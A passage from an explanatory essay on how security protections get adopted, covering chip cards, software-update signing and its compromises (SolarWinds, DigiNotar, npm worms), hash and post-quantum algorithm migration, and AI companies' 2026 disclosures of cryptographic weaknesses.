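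The plan still came late, after thieves had taken at least 45 million card numbers from the retailer TJX by early 2007 and about 130 million from the payment processor Heartland in 2008. Visa also had a commercial motive, since the new terminals could accept payments from mobile phones.

Visa counted 392,000 American merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and about 2.7 million at the end of 2017. Counterfeit fraud at merchants that had upgraded fell by 76 percent over the two years to December 2017. The Federal Reserve's estimates, which cover all merchants, are less encouraging. Fraud on cards used in person fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, but fraud on remote purchases rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Some of that increase would have happened anyway as people shopped more online. Gas stations, where new pumps are expensive, had until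 2017 to install chip readers, and the networks later extended the deadline to April 2021.

Visa could set a date because every bank and shop that took its cards had agreed to its rules. Nobody has the same control over checks, because state legislatures enact the Uniform Commercial Code one by one and the Federal Reserve can change only part of the system by regulation. A comparable rule for checks might put the loss from an altered payee on the paying bank unless it had offered the customer payee matching. That would give the paying bank, which has access to the customer's records, a reason to use them, but the large banks that hold most business accounts would probably oppose it.

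## Signed software updates: what each compromise added

Operating system and browser makers control their users' devices even more than card networks control shops, because their own software determines whether an update can run. They can add a check to every device at almost no cost per copy. Software publishers therefore adopted signatures before they suffered a major forgery. Attackers have since found ways around the signatures, and most of the later protections followed a particular break-in.

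### The steps of a signed update

Developers write source code, and a build server turns it into the program that users run. The publisher's system then signs the program and puts it on a download server. Other organizations often run copies of that server, called mirrors. An attacker can interfere at any of these steps.

| Step | What normally happens | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Build | A server turns source code into a program | Add malicious code before the publisher signs |
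| Hash | The publisher's system computes the program's fingerprint | Make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, if the hash function is weak |
| Sign | The system combines the fingerprint with the private key | Steal the key, or make the signing system sign a bad file |
| Certify | A certificate authority ties the key to the publisher's name | Get a certificate in someone else's name |
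| Distribute | Download servers and mirrors deliver the file | Swap the file, or keep offering an old version with known flaws |
| Check | The device tests the signature and certificate | Target devices that don't check, or users who ignore the warning |

Attacks on the hash are rare, though the makers of the Flame malware used one against Microsoft, which discovered it in 2012. In general, the earlier in the process an attacker gets in, the less the later steps help. The device's check can catch a file swapped on a download server, but not code added on the build server, because the publisher signs that code as part of the update.

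### Signatures before the first major forgery

In 1996 Microsoft was about to let web pages run small programs called ActiveX controls, which could do anything on a visitor's computer that the visitor could do. The danger was obvious in advance, and Microsoft announced a signing system called Authenticode that June. O'Reilly's *Microsoft's Authenticode Technology* says that Microsoft designed it to reduce the danger by making publishers accountable for their programs. The system was available by August 7, according to Microsoft (1996), with the certificate authority VeriSign issuing the IDs for publishers. By September 10 more than 50 software companies supported it. No banknote has come close to such early adoption, with a lead time of months.

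Holding a publisher accountable doesn't make its software safe, as a programmer named Fred McLain soon showed by getting a certificate and signing an ActiveX control that shut down the visitor's computer. VeriSign revoked his certificate, but browsers had no routine way to learn of a revocation until Microsoft released Authenticode 2.0 in June 1997. If a check fails, the browser displays a warning but the user can still download the program, according to Microsoft's *Code Signing and Security on the Internet*.

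Linux distributions, which package free software into complete operating systems, adopted signatures at different times. Red Hat's package format could include a signature by the mid-1990s. In November 2003, intruders broke into several of Debian's servers but did not alter its packages. Debian did not release a stable version that checked signatures automatically until April 2007.

### Certificates in Microsoft's name

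On January 29 and 30, 2001, VeriSign issued two certificates to someone who falsely claimed to work for Microsoft. The holder could sign any program as "Microsoft Corporation". Users would generally see a warning before such a program ran, but the warning would give them no reason to doubt the name, according to the security advisory *CA 2001 04* (2001). VeriSign told Microsoft in mid-March, and on March 22 a Microsoft (2001) bulletin listed every version of Windows from Windows 95 on as affected.

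VeriSign had revoked the certificates, but Windows couldn't detect this. Programs look up revoked certificates at an address written in the certificate, and VeriSign's code-signing certificates didn't include one. The feature introduced in 1997 had failed its first serious test. Microsoft had to send customers an update that blocked the two certificates directly. It did so less than a week after its warning, according to its *Response to Inaccurate Crypto-Gram Article on VeriSign Certificates*. A press report on the Information Security News mailing list said there was no evidence at that point that anyone had used the certificates. The case did little harm, but it showed Microsoft that it needed its own way to block a bad certificate.

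### Attacks that researchers found first

Most Linux users get software through a package manager, a program that fetches packages from the distribution's servers or from mirrors run by volunteers. Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008) examined ten package managers in *A Look In the Mirror*. Three checked no signatures, so anyone who controlled a mirror could send users any program. The other seven checked signatures but were still vulnerable, because a signature shows who made a file but not whether it is the latest version.

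An attacker without a key could exploit this in two ways. In a replay attack, the attacker's mirror offers an old, correctly signed package with a known security hole to someone installing it for the first time. In a freeze attack, the mirror keeps sending the same list of packages, so the user never learns that a fix exists. Cappos and colleagues used false credentials to obtain official mirrors from all five distributions they tried. They calculated that an attacker with one mirror could take over or crash hundreds to thousands of computers a week.

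The remedies required only small changes. If the distribution signs and dates the master list of packages, the package manager can reject any list older than the last one it received, which stops replays. If the list also expires, a freeze can last only until the expiry date. Three of the package managers already had the date and only needed to check it. Signing the packages as well as the list added 2 to 5 percent overhead.

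The CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of security flaws, contacted many of the distributions. *Package managers still vulnerable* (Samuel and Cappos, 2009) reports that by February 2009 most major package managers had begun work on fixes, although some of the most popular still left users exposed. A demonstration prompted this early adoption, before any known criminal use. Low cost and the publicity from researchers naming the vulnerable programs probably each mattered as much as the evidence.

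### Stolen keys

In August 2008 an intruder broke into the server that Fedora, a Linux distribution, used to sign its software. Fedora couldn't rule out that the intruder had the key, so it sent users a new one, but used the old key to vouch for it. Around the same time, an intruder at Red Hat signed malicious versions of OpenSSH, a widely used remote login program. Red Hat's key was in special hardware and apparently never left it, but the intruder didn't need to take it because the system would sign whatever it received. Red Hat also had no secure way to tell its users' computers to stop trusting those packages.

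Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, proposed to assume that thieves will sometimes get a key and to limit what they can do with it. Their design, The Update Framework (TUF), grew out of an updater for Tor, an anonymity network whose developers had reason to worry about governments. TUF divides authority among four roles, each with its own keys:

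- The root role lists which keys are valid for every role. Its keys are seldom needed and can stay offline.
- The targets role lists the genuine files with their fingerprints.
- The release role lists the current version of every other list, so that an attacker can't mix old and new ones.
- The timestamp role signs a short statement of which release is the latest. The statement expires quickly, so its key can sit on an ordinary server.

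A thief with the timestamp key can only freeze updates for a while. To install malicious software, the thief needs the targets, release and timestamp keys together, or the root keys. A role can also require several signatures. If each key has a 5 percent chance of being stolen in a year and two of three keys must sign, the chance that a thief gets enough of them is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 percent. This assumes the thefts are independent, so the chance is higher if the publisher keeps all three keys on one server.

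TUF took years to reach many users. Samuel and colleagues built a prototype for PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, when it had over 8,000 packages and no protection for updates. The Python community did not accept a plan to use TUF there until 2020. Docker, which distributes packaged server software, offered a version from 2015, but users had to turn checking on. When Docker announced in 2025 that it would retire this version, fewer than 0.05 percent of downloads used it. A version for cars, where one manufacturer controls both the server and the vehicle, had better prospects. *Securing Over the Air Updates Against Nation State Actors* (Cappos, 2017) summarized the premise as "Keys will be stolen or used by attackers".

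The best-known theft of signing keys came to light in the summer of 2010. Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, included drivers (programs that control hardware) with valid signatures from two Taiwanese companies, Realtek and JMicron, whose keys the attackers had evidently stolen. VeriSign revoked the certificates in July, after the worm had spread for about a year. The obvious remedy was to keep keys in hardware that will not release them, but the industry body that sets the rules for certificate authorities did not require this for new code-signing certificates until June 2023. Red Hat's experience suggests that even hardware storage prevents the theft of keys better than their misuse.

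### DigiNotar and public certificate logs

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. Someone used one of them to pose as Google and intercept the email of people in Iran. About 300,000 internet addresses there connected to the fake site. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July, revoked the false certificates it found and did not tell the public. The fraud came out in late August, when an Iranian user asked on a Google forum why Chrome was showing a warning. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and it went bankrupt in September.

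The false certificates also covered names that Microsoft used for Windows updates. Microsoft said the certificates couldn't be used to install malware, because Windows accepted only updates signed with Microsoft's own key. By contrast, Samuel and colleagues had found in 2010 that Firefox's updater on Mac and Linux relied entirely on the secure connection to the server, so a false certificate for that server could have let an attacker install malware.

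Browsers trusted hundreds of authorities, and any of them could issue a certificate for any site without the site's owner finding out. Later in 2011 two Google engineers, Ben Laurie and Adam Langley, proposed Certificate Transparency, in which authorities submit every certificate to public logs and site owners search the logs for certificates they never requested.

A log has to be hard to edit in secret. It combines the fingerprints of its certificates in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint remains for the whole log. Deleting or changing an old entry would change that final fingerprint, which outsiders keep copies of. Proving that a log with a billion entries contains a certain certificate takes only about 30 fingerprints, because each round of pairing halves the number and 2³⁰ is about a billion.

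Chrome began requiring some certificates to be recorded in logs in 2015, and extended the requirement to all new ones from the end of April 2018, almost seven years after the DigiNotar breach. The logs don't prevent false certificates, but they help people discover them sooner. In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for its own domain that employees of the certificate authority Symantec had issued without permission. After further lapses came to light, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in 2018. The requirement covers only websites, and there was no equivalent for the certificates that publishers use to sign programs.

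### SolarWinds and build records

Orion, a program from the Texas company SolarWinds, monitors computer networks for large organizations. In early 2020, attackers put a program on SolarWinds' build server that waited for an Orion build to start, swapped one source file for a version with a hidden entry point, and then put the original back. SolarWinds signed the resulting software and released it in updates starting in March. Up to 18,000 customers installed them. The attackers, whom the American government later identified as Russian intelligence, went on to break into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December while investigating a break-in to its own network.

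In the SolarWinds compromise, the signature, the certificate, the download server and the customer's check all worked as intended. They had also worked in 2017, when about 2.3 million people installed a version of the cleaning program CCleaner that attackers had altered before its publisher signed it, and in 2018, when hackers used the computer maker ASUS's update system. The weakness was therefore already public when SolarWinds prompted action on it. SolarWinds differed in that its victims included the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, and the government could change what it bought.

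Two remedies for software in general appeared in 2021. SLSA, which Google published in June, is a set of levels for build records. A build record is a statement signed by the build service that identifies the source code, instructions and server used to produce a file. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) names SolarWinds among the incidents that motivated such records, but Google had by then used a similar system internally for about eight years. Sigstore, launched in March, removes the need for a long-lived private key. A developer or build service proves its identity through an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts only minutes. A public log records each signature, much as the certificate logs record certificates. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the log shows who signed a file but not which registry delivered it.

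A build record alone would not have exposed the SolarWinds forgery, because an accurate record would have shown the right server and genuine source code. Independent rebuilding would have worked better. If a second organization builds the same source code on its own server and gets a different program, one of the two builds is suspect. This requires a publisher to share its source code and make its builds exactly repeatable, which few commercial publishers do.

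### Government rules after SolarWinds

In May 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to buy software only from suppliers that followed secure development practices, including protection of the build server. In September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to collect a signed statement of compliance from each supplier. The standard form was not ready until March 2024, and the first deadline for critical software came that June, so the first statements came about three years after the order.

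In January 2025 Biden signed a further order that would have made suppliers send evidence with their statements, but President Trump removed that part in June. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the general requirement and left each agency to decide what to ask for. It called the requirement burdensome and said it put compliance ahead of security. The criticism is partly fair, since nobody routinely tested the statements and SolarWinds could probably have signed one in good faith. But a supplier that knowingly signs a false statement to the government risks heavy damages, so the form gave executives a personal reason to ask about their build servers.

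The European Union has gone the other way with its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, which covers nearly all products with software sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product, or of a severe incident such as an attack on its build or update system, must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. From December 2027, manufacturers must also meet security requirements, including a secure way to distribute updates. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In the break-even formula, this raises s, the share of the loss that the manufacturer bears. The reporting deadline addresses cases like DigiNotar, which kept quiet for more than a month.

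### Worms in open-source packages

Programs now consist largely of free packages that developers download from registries such as npm, GitHub's registry for JavaScript. A single project may depend on hundreds of packages whose maintainers its developers don't know. In 2010 Samuel and colleagues found that none of the programming-language package tools they examined authenticated updates. Thieves took over a popular npm package with stolen credentials in 2018 and several more in the fall of 2021. npm then began to require maintainers of its 100 most widely used packages to use two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password. In 2023 it added records of how packages were built.

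In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud automated the theft. It runs when a developer installs an infected package, searches the computer for passwords and access tokens, and uses them to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages. On March 31, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a very popular package, through its lead maintainer's account. On July 14 Microsoft (2026) identified a coordinated attack on the AsyncAPI packages.

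A worm in May 2026 got valid build records for its forgeries. SLSA (2026) describes how it reached TanStack, a widely used set of web development packages:

1. The attacker proposed a change to the project from an outside account. A misconfigured automatic check ran the attacker's code with the project's own permissions.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of files that separate build jobs share to save time.
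3. The real release job later loaded the altered files, which copied the job's temporary identity token from memory and used it to publish 84 malicious package files.

The records correctly named the project, job and server. npm's records meet SLSA's Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot tamper with another and that the code in a build cannot reach the signing credentials. SLSA argues that these requirements would have blocked the attack. It also notes that the jobs that published the malicious files ended in failure, so an alert for releases from failed jobs could have caught them within minutes.

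Muncaster (2026) reports in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that ChainDrop, which began on August 4, hit more than 430 packages with a combined two billion monthly installs. The install figure overstates the worm's reach because it measures normal traffic, not downloads of the infected versions. Most of it also comes from file-entry-cache, flat-cache and keyv, and since the first depends on the second and the second on the third, one installation often counts three times. The attackers took over the GitHub account of keyv's maintainer, added the worm to the source code and released it, which again produced valid build records. The worm then spread mostly through stolen tokens. Microsoft found that many of the infected versions had no matching change in the public source code, so comparing each package with its source would have exposed them.

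GitHub changed its defaults between March and July 2026. An important account that changes its email address can't publish for 72 hours, and npm no longer runs a package's install scripts automatically, which is how the worm usually got in. Maintainers can also choose to hold each release until someone approves it with a second factor. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (2026), by GitHub engineers Greg Ose and Zachary Steindler, argues that there is no single fix because the attacks combine several weaknesses. According to *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026), GitHub plans a January 2027 change that will stop automated tokens from publishing directly without a second factor.

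InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) describes programmers' disagreement over these delays. One critic had bought the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars, which made it possible to reset the author's password and reach the computers of roughly 70,000 companies. He thought a 72-hour freeze would not have helped and wanted authors to sign packages with their own keys, as Linux distributions do. Another programmer replied that Linux is safer because fewer people can publish and updates wait before release. The TanStack attack supports the second view, since a compromised build system will sign compromised packages. But a key kept on the author's own computer, outside the build system, would have been a real obstacle to that attack. It would have helped less against ChainDrop, which searched developers'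 computers for credentials.

Scanning is no substitute for either. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the security company Aikido found the already documented Shai-Hulud code in four new npm releases.

### How many publishers sign, and how many users check

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared registries for ordinary software, server software and machine learning models. It found that whether publishers signed their packages depended mainly on the registry's policy, and less on news of attacks or new engineering standards. Mandates increased the number of signatures, good tools improved their quality, and maintainers who started signing tended to continue.

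Newer figures show the same pattern. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires a signature on every file, and 99 percent of the packages sampled in *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) had one. Build records are voluntary on npm and PyPI, and about 43 percent of the sampled npm packages and 40 percent of the sampled PyPI packages had them. The samples cover packages with regular releases, so the rates for all packages are probably lower. On npm, 51 percent of popular packages had records, compared with 26 percent of packages drawn at random.

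Few users check build records. Since November 2025, the package manager pnpm has offered a setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. It is off by default, and Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public projects on GitHub that had turned it on, 37 percent of which exempted at least some releases. The exemptions are understandable, because with the setting on, 1.6 percent of the most popular packages and 7.6 percent of recently updated ones would not install. One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. It was a genuine security fix, but a maintainer had published it by hand, so it had no build record.

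The setting also missed most of the malicious releases in a test by Santos-Grueiro, who replayed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 that used stolen credentials. It flagged only 17 of the 41 releases, because the other packages had never published build records to compare the new releases with. The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 through by adding a record of their own, since pnpm checks whether a record exists but not whose it is.

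Waiting before installing new releases did better. Half of the malicious releases were online for 3.1 hours or less before removal, so waiting a day would have avoided 36 of the 41, and waiting a week would have avoided 40. If the attacks were equally harmful, a one-day delay would have prevented 88 percent of the loss with almost no effort. This assumes that attackers don't adapt, and malicious code that stayed inactive for a week would defeat the delay. Waiting also postpones genuine security fixes. Since version 11, pnpm has waited one day by default, though it will still install a newer release if no older one meets the version requirements.

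## Replacing a signature algorithm before it fails

Delays, hardware key storage and public logs all depend on the mathematics behind a signature being sound. If it fails, an attacker can forge a valid signature without breaking into anything, and the publisher has no theft to discover. Software makers have already had to abandon two hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, for this reason. Governments and companies are now replacing the signature algorithms themselves.

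### Forging without a key

A publisher signs a file's fingerprint, which is computed by a hash function, so the signature is equally valid for any other file with the same fingerprint. Two such files are called a collision. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible files than fingerprints, but a good hash function makes them infeasible to find. If the fingerprint is n bits long, finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2^(n/2) attempts. That is 2⁶⁴ for MD5, 2⁸⁰ for SHA-1 and 2¹²⁸ for their replacement, SHA-256. Cryptographers call a hash function broken when someone finds a much faster way to find collisions.

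An attacker who can produce collisions can make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash, get the harmless one signed, and attach the signature to the other. This works only if the signer signs a file the attacker prepared. Matching the hash of a file someone else wrote is far harder, and nobody has done it in practice, even for MD5. Organizations that sign what strangers send them, above all certificate authorities, are therefore the most exposed.

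A break in the signature algorithm itself is worse, because it lets an attacker work out the private key from the public one. The attacker can then sign anything in the publisher's name without anyone's cooperation. Keeping the key in special hardware doesn't help, and neither does issuing a new key for the same algorithm. Old signatures also lose their value, because a forger can backdate a new file.

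| Algorithm | First warning | Public demonstration | Known misuse | Change completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 1996 | 2004 (collision), 2008 (forged certificate authority) | Flame, found in 2012 | 2014, in Windows |
| SHA-1 | 2005 | 2017 | None | 2017, in the main browsers |
| RSA and elliptic-curve signatures | 1994 | None | None | Planned for 2030 to 2035 |

### MD5 and Flame

In 1996 the German cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a collision in the main component of MD5, and some experts began advising people to stop using it, but few did. In August 2004 a team led by the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang presented collisions in the full MD5 function. The colliding data were meaningless, which made the result easy to dismiss as academic.

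In December 2008 seven researchers announced that they had used an MD5 collision to forge a certificate authority that every major browser would trust. They had collected about 30,000 website certificates and found that some 9,000 still relied on MD5, nearly all of them from RapidSSL, a certificate authority owned by VeriSign. They bought an ordinary certificate from RapidSSL, and its signature was also valid for the forged authority's certificate. With the forged certificate, they could have vouched for a fake copy of any secure website. They made it expire in 2004 so that nobody could misuse it, warned browser makers in advance, and held back some technical details for several months. VeriSign stopped using MD5 for RapidSSL certificates on the day of the announcement.

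Microsoft warned its customers about MD5 that day too, but its own licensing service for remote-desktop software went on using MD5 to sign certificates that were also valid for signing programs. The makers of Flame, a spying program found on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East in May 2012, used this weakness to pass their program off as a Windows update. The forged certificate probably dates from early 2010. After DigiNotar, Microsoft had reassured users that Windows accepted only updates signed with Microsoft's own key, but the forged certificate passed that check because it led back to Microsoft.

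Microsoft blocked the certificates in June 2012, within days of the discovery. In February 2014, 18 years after Dobbertin's warning, it sent Windows users an update that rejected most certificates relying on MD5. Microsoft had known about the weakness, and good replacements had been available for years, but it had missed one old service. This suggests that finding every use of an algorithm can be harder than replacing it.

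### SHA-1

Browser makers decided to retire SHA-1 years before anyone publicly produced a collision. In February 2005 Wang and two colleagues announced a theoretical attack that needed about 2⁶⁹ steps instead of 2⁸⁰, roughly 2,000 times fewer but still too many for anyone to try. The replacement, SHA-2, had been an American standard since 2002. In 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures by the end of 2010, and it later extended the deadline to the end of 2013.

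Most websites did nothing until browser makers set dates. Microsoft announced in November 2013 that Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 website certificates in 2017. In September 2014 Google said that Chrome would begin showing warnings much sooner on sites whose certificates expired after 2015. The browser makers could work from a 2012 forecast by Jesse Walker, a cryptographer at Intel, who estimated that a collision would cost about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. In 2015 researchers put the cost at $75,000 to $120,000, and certificate authorities dropped a proposal to issue SHA-1 certificates for another year.

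Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public certificate authorities in January 2017. On February 23, Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, which took about nine quintillion computations to produce. Firefox finished phasing out SHA-1 certificates the next day, and Microsoft's browsers followed in May. Nobody has reported a criminal use of a SHA-1 collision.

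The change from SHA-1 to SHA-2 was early by the definition used for banknotes, but it took 12 years from the first warning, even though SHA-2 was available throughout. Equipment already in use was the hardest to update. In 2016 the payment company Worldpay had more than 10,000 card terminals that could not process SHA-2 certificates, so Mozilla, which makes Firefox, allowed it nine new SHA-1 certificates after the cutoff. Some uses of SHA-1 remain, and NIST has given federal agencies until the end of 2030 to remove it entirely.

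### Post-quantum signatures

Almost all software signatures today use RSA or elliptic curves. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer could work out the private keys of these systems. Nobody has built one that large. Cryptographers had no agreed replacement, so the time allowed for the switch had to include designing one.

NIST asked for candidates in December 2016 and received 82 proposals for encryption and signatures. *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017), NIST's timeline of the process, lists six conferences on the proposals between 2018 and 2025. The long review proved worthwhile in 2022, when a researcher broke Rainbow, one of three signature schemes in the final round, with a weekend of computing on a laptop. In August 2024 NIST (2024) issued the first three standards from the process and encouraged administrators to begin changing over as soon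 as possible. Two of the standards are for signatures. ML-DSA relies on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions, and SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. In 2020 NIST had already standardized another method based only on hash functions for signing firmware, the built-in software that starts a device.

The new signatures are large. The smallest version of ML-DSA produces 2,420-byte signatures, compared with 64 bytes for the usual elliptic-curve kind. The extra size matters for small chips and for web connections that carry several signatures each.

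Governments set deadlines based on the forecast alone. A NIST draft of November 2024 proposed phasing out weaker versions of RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and all of them after 2035. President Trump ordered a faster transition in June 2026. In October the NSA, the American code-breaking agency that also sets security rules for classified and military networks, announced that new commercial equipment for those networks must support the new algorithms from 2027. Operators have until 2030 to phase out equipment that can't support them.

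### Mosca's inequality and a 15-year device

The usual test for when to start comes from Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada. An institution should act now if

x + y > z

For signatures, x is the number of years a signature must be trusted, y is the number of years the migration will take, and z is the number of years until someone breaks the algorithm.

Take a company that makes industrial controllers with a 15-year life. The chip contains a fixed public key that checks firmware and cannot be changed after sale. If the company starts at the end of 2026 and needs five years to redesign its products, it sells the last old controller at the end of 2031, and that controller retires at the end of 2046. Here x + y is 20, so the company should already be working on the change unless it is confident that no break will come for 20 years. If it sells a million controllers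 a year, the exposure looks like this:

| Year of the break | Old controllers still in use | Latest safe starting year |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 15 million | 2011 |
| 2036 | 10 million | 2016 |
| 2041 | 5 million | 2021 |
| 2046 | None | 2026 |

To be safe against a break in 2036, the company would have had to start in 2016, when NIST was only asking for candidates. Each further year of delay adds a million exposed controllers, provided the break comes after the last old one is sold and before it is retired. The inequality can't be used to set the budget, because z is a guess. As with the security thread, the company has to weight the loss by its probability, and the long lead time weakens the case for waiting.

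If the controller maker halves its migration time, x + y falls only from 20 years to 17.5. For a phone that can receive a new public key within six months, the same improvement cuts the total from 5.5 years to 3. The controller maker gains more by reducing x, for example by designing the chip to accept a new algorithm later. But the update that installs the new algorithm must carry a signature the chip already accepts, so the company has to send it before the old algorithm is broken. Fedora faced a similar problem in 2008 when it used a possibly stolen key to authenticate its replacement.

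The NSA calls this danger "trust now, exploit later". The same arithmetic applies to the better-known danger that spies will store encrypted messages until they can read them, except that x is then the number of years a message must stay secret. An attacker can't forge a signature until the algorithm is broken, so a publisher that replaces every device in time loses nothing. But replacing devices can't protect encrypted messages that someone has already copied.

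### What the AI companies disclosed

Until 2026 most estimates of z concerned quantum computers, but a mathematical discovery can also break an algorithm. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had used its model Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. They also improved attacks on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

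On November 30 Anthropic published further results on lattices, this time relevant to ML-DSA and the encryption standard ML-KEM. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, found that the main result, a new quantum attack, breaks neither standard. Against both, the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. It matters because it would make the security of such systems grow much more slowly with their size than cryptographers had believed. The group expects the attack to improve, and it recommended continuing the transition, choosing the highest security level each application can support, combining algorithms that rely on different mathematics, and standardizing more alternatives. Other results in the same collection strengthened the case for less structured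 lattices.

In a separate joint statement on December 2, the White House cyber office, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their transition immediately. It singled out firmware signatures because a device's owner may be unable to change the algorithm without replacing the hardware. It recommended starting with an inventory of the algorithms in use, which might have caught Microsoft's forgotten licensing service. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer, as saying that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

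Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and are working with it on what to disclose. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and pose no immediate threat to the public.

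They did not name the algorithms, describe the methods, or say exactly when they made the discoveries. The public statements do not make clear whether an attack would need a quantum computer, how much it would cost, or whether it could forge signatures, read messages or both. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects guesses from well-informed outsiders. Several of them suspect elliptic curves, but nobody with authority has confirmed any of the guesses.

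Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. His agency had learned of it through classified channels. He expected that only states, not criminals, would be able to exploit it.

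The schedules changed unevenly. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. NIST (2026) published transition guidelines for federal agencies on October 27, then promised a more aggressive timetable in a December 3 statement. By Soghoian's summary, NIST also said in that statement that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but it did not directly address the undisclosed findings. The NCSC called for urgent action but kept its dates, which give the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Whitehouse said that these dates "aren't optional" and that doubts about whether quantum computers would ever arrive no longer excused delay.

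He also said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic. That figure doesn't cover signatures, which have moved much more slowly. A connection can have post-quantum encryption and still depend on an elliptic-curve certificate to prove whose site it is.

### Whether to limit the research

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that people trust cryptography because it has survived attempts to break it. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. The Flame malware supports this view. Cryptographers who examined its forged certificate found a collision technique that differed from the published ones, so its makers had their own experts. Public researchers probably would not have stopped them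 by keeping quiet, but their public demonstration in 2008 got VeriSign to act in a day.

The timing may also be fortunate. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green said that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was already choosing new algorithms, unless AI undermines all the hard problems at once (quoted in Willison 2026). Finding a weakness in HAWK before it is adopted does far less damage than finding one in ML-DSA after a billion devices depend on it.

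The argument for limits is that AI might remove the need for the rare expertise that Flame's makers had. The companies partly accept this. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks. These measures slow copying of this work, but they don't apply to other laboratories, including foreign ones.

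Soghoian warns that secrecy will leave people without solid information, so they will panic and rush their migration, which costs more than a planned one and can take down important systems. Secrecy also prevents independent checking. Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can verify a complete attack by running it, but for subtler results, experts must check that a proof establishes the right claim, even if a machine has verified it. For the December findings, outsiders have to rely on the companies and on governments, one of which also breaks codes. Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept quiet to use them, though he has no evidence that it did.

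There is a strong case for withholding the methods, because many devices will need years to change, but a weaker one for withholding the names of the algorithms. Naming them would help attackers decide where to look, but the same guesses are already circulating, and controller makers would learn which products to redesign first. In 2008 the researchers named MD5 and RapidSSL at once and withheld only technical details. That was an acceptable risk because VeriSign could fix the main problem in hours. Nobody can fix the problem that quickly when the key is built into a chip, so the government may reasonably want a head start for its most sensitive equipment before it says more.

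## DNA evidence: standards set by courtroom challenges

Outsiders cannot yet check the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported, but a defendant in an American criminal court can demand a laboratory's records and call experts to criticize its DNA evidence. The best-known challenge of this kind was a 1989 hearing in the murder case against Joseph Castro. Forensic scientists had already begun writing standards for DNA laboratories, although the hearing often gets credit for the standards that laboratories now follow. The courts gave laboratories a reason to follow them.

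### From a sample to a match probability

A laboratory extracts DNA from a stain or swab, makes millions of copies of short stretches at certain sites, and measures their lengths. Each stretch contains a short sequence that repeats, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. Everyone inherits one version of each site from each parent, so a profile has two lengths per site. The laboratory compares the profile of the evidence with the suspect's, and a real difference at any site rules the suspect out. In the 1980s laboratories used an older method that showed DNA fragments as bands on X-ray film, and they compared only three to five sites. They now usually compare 20 or more.

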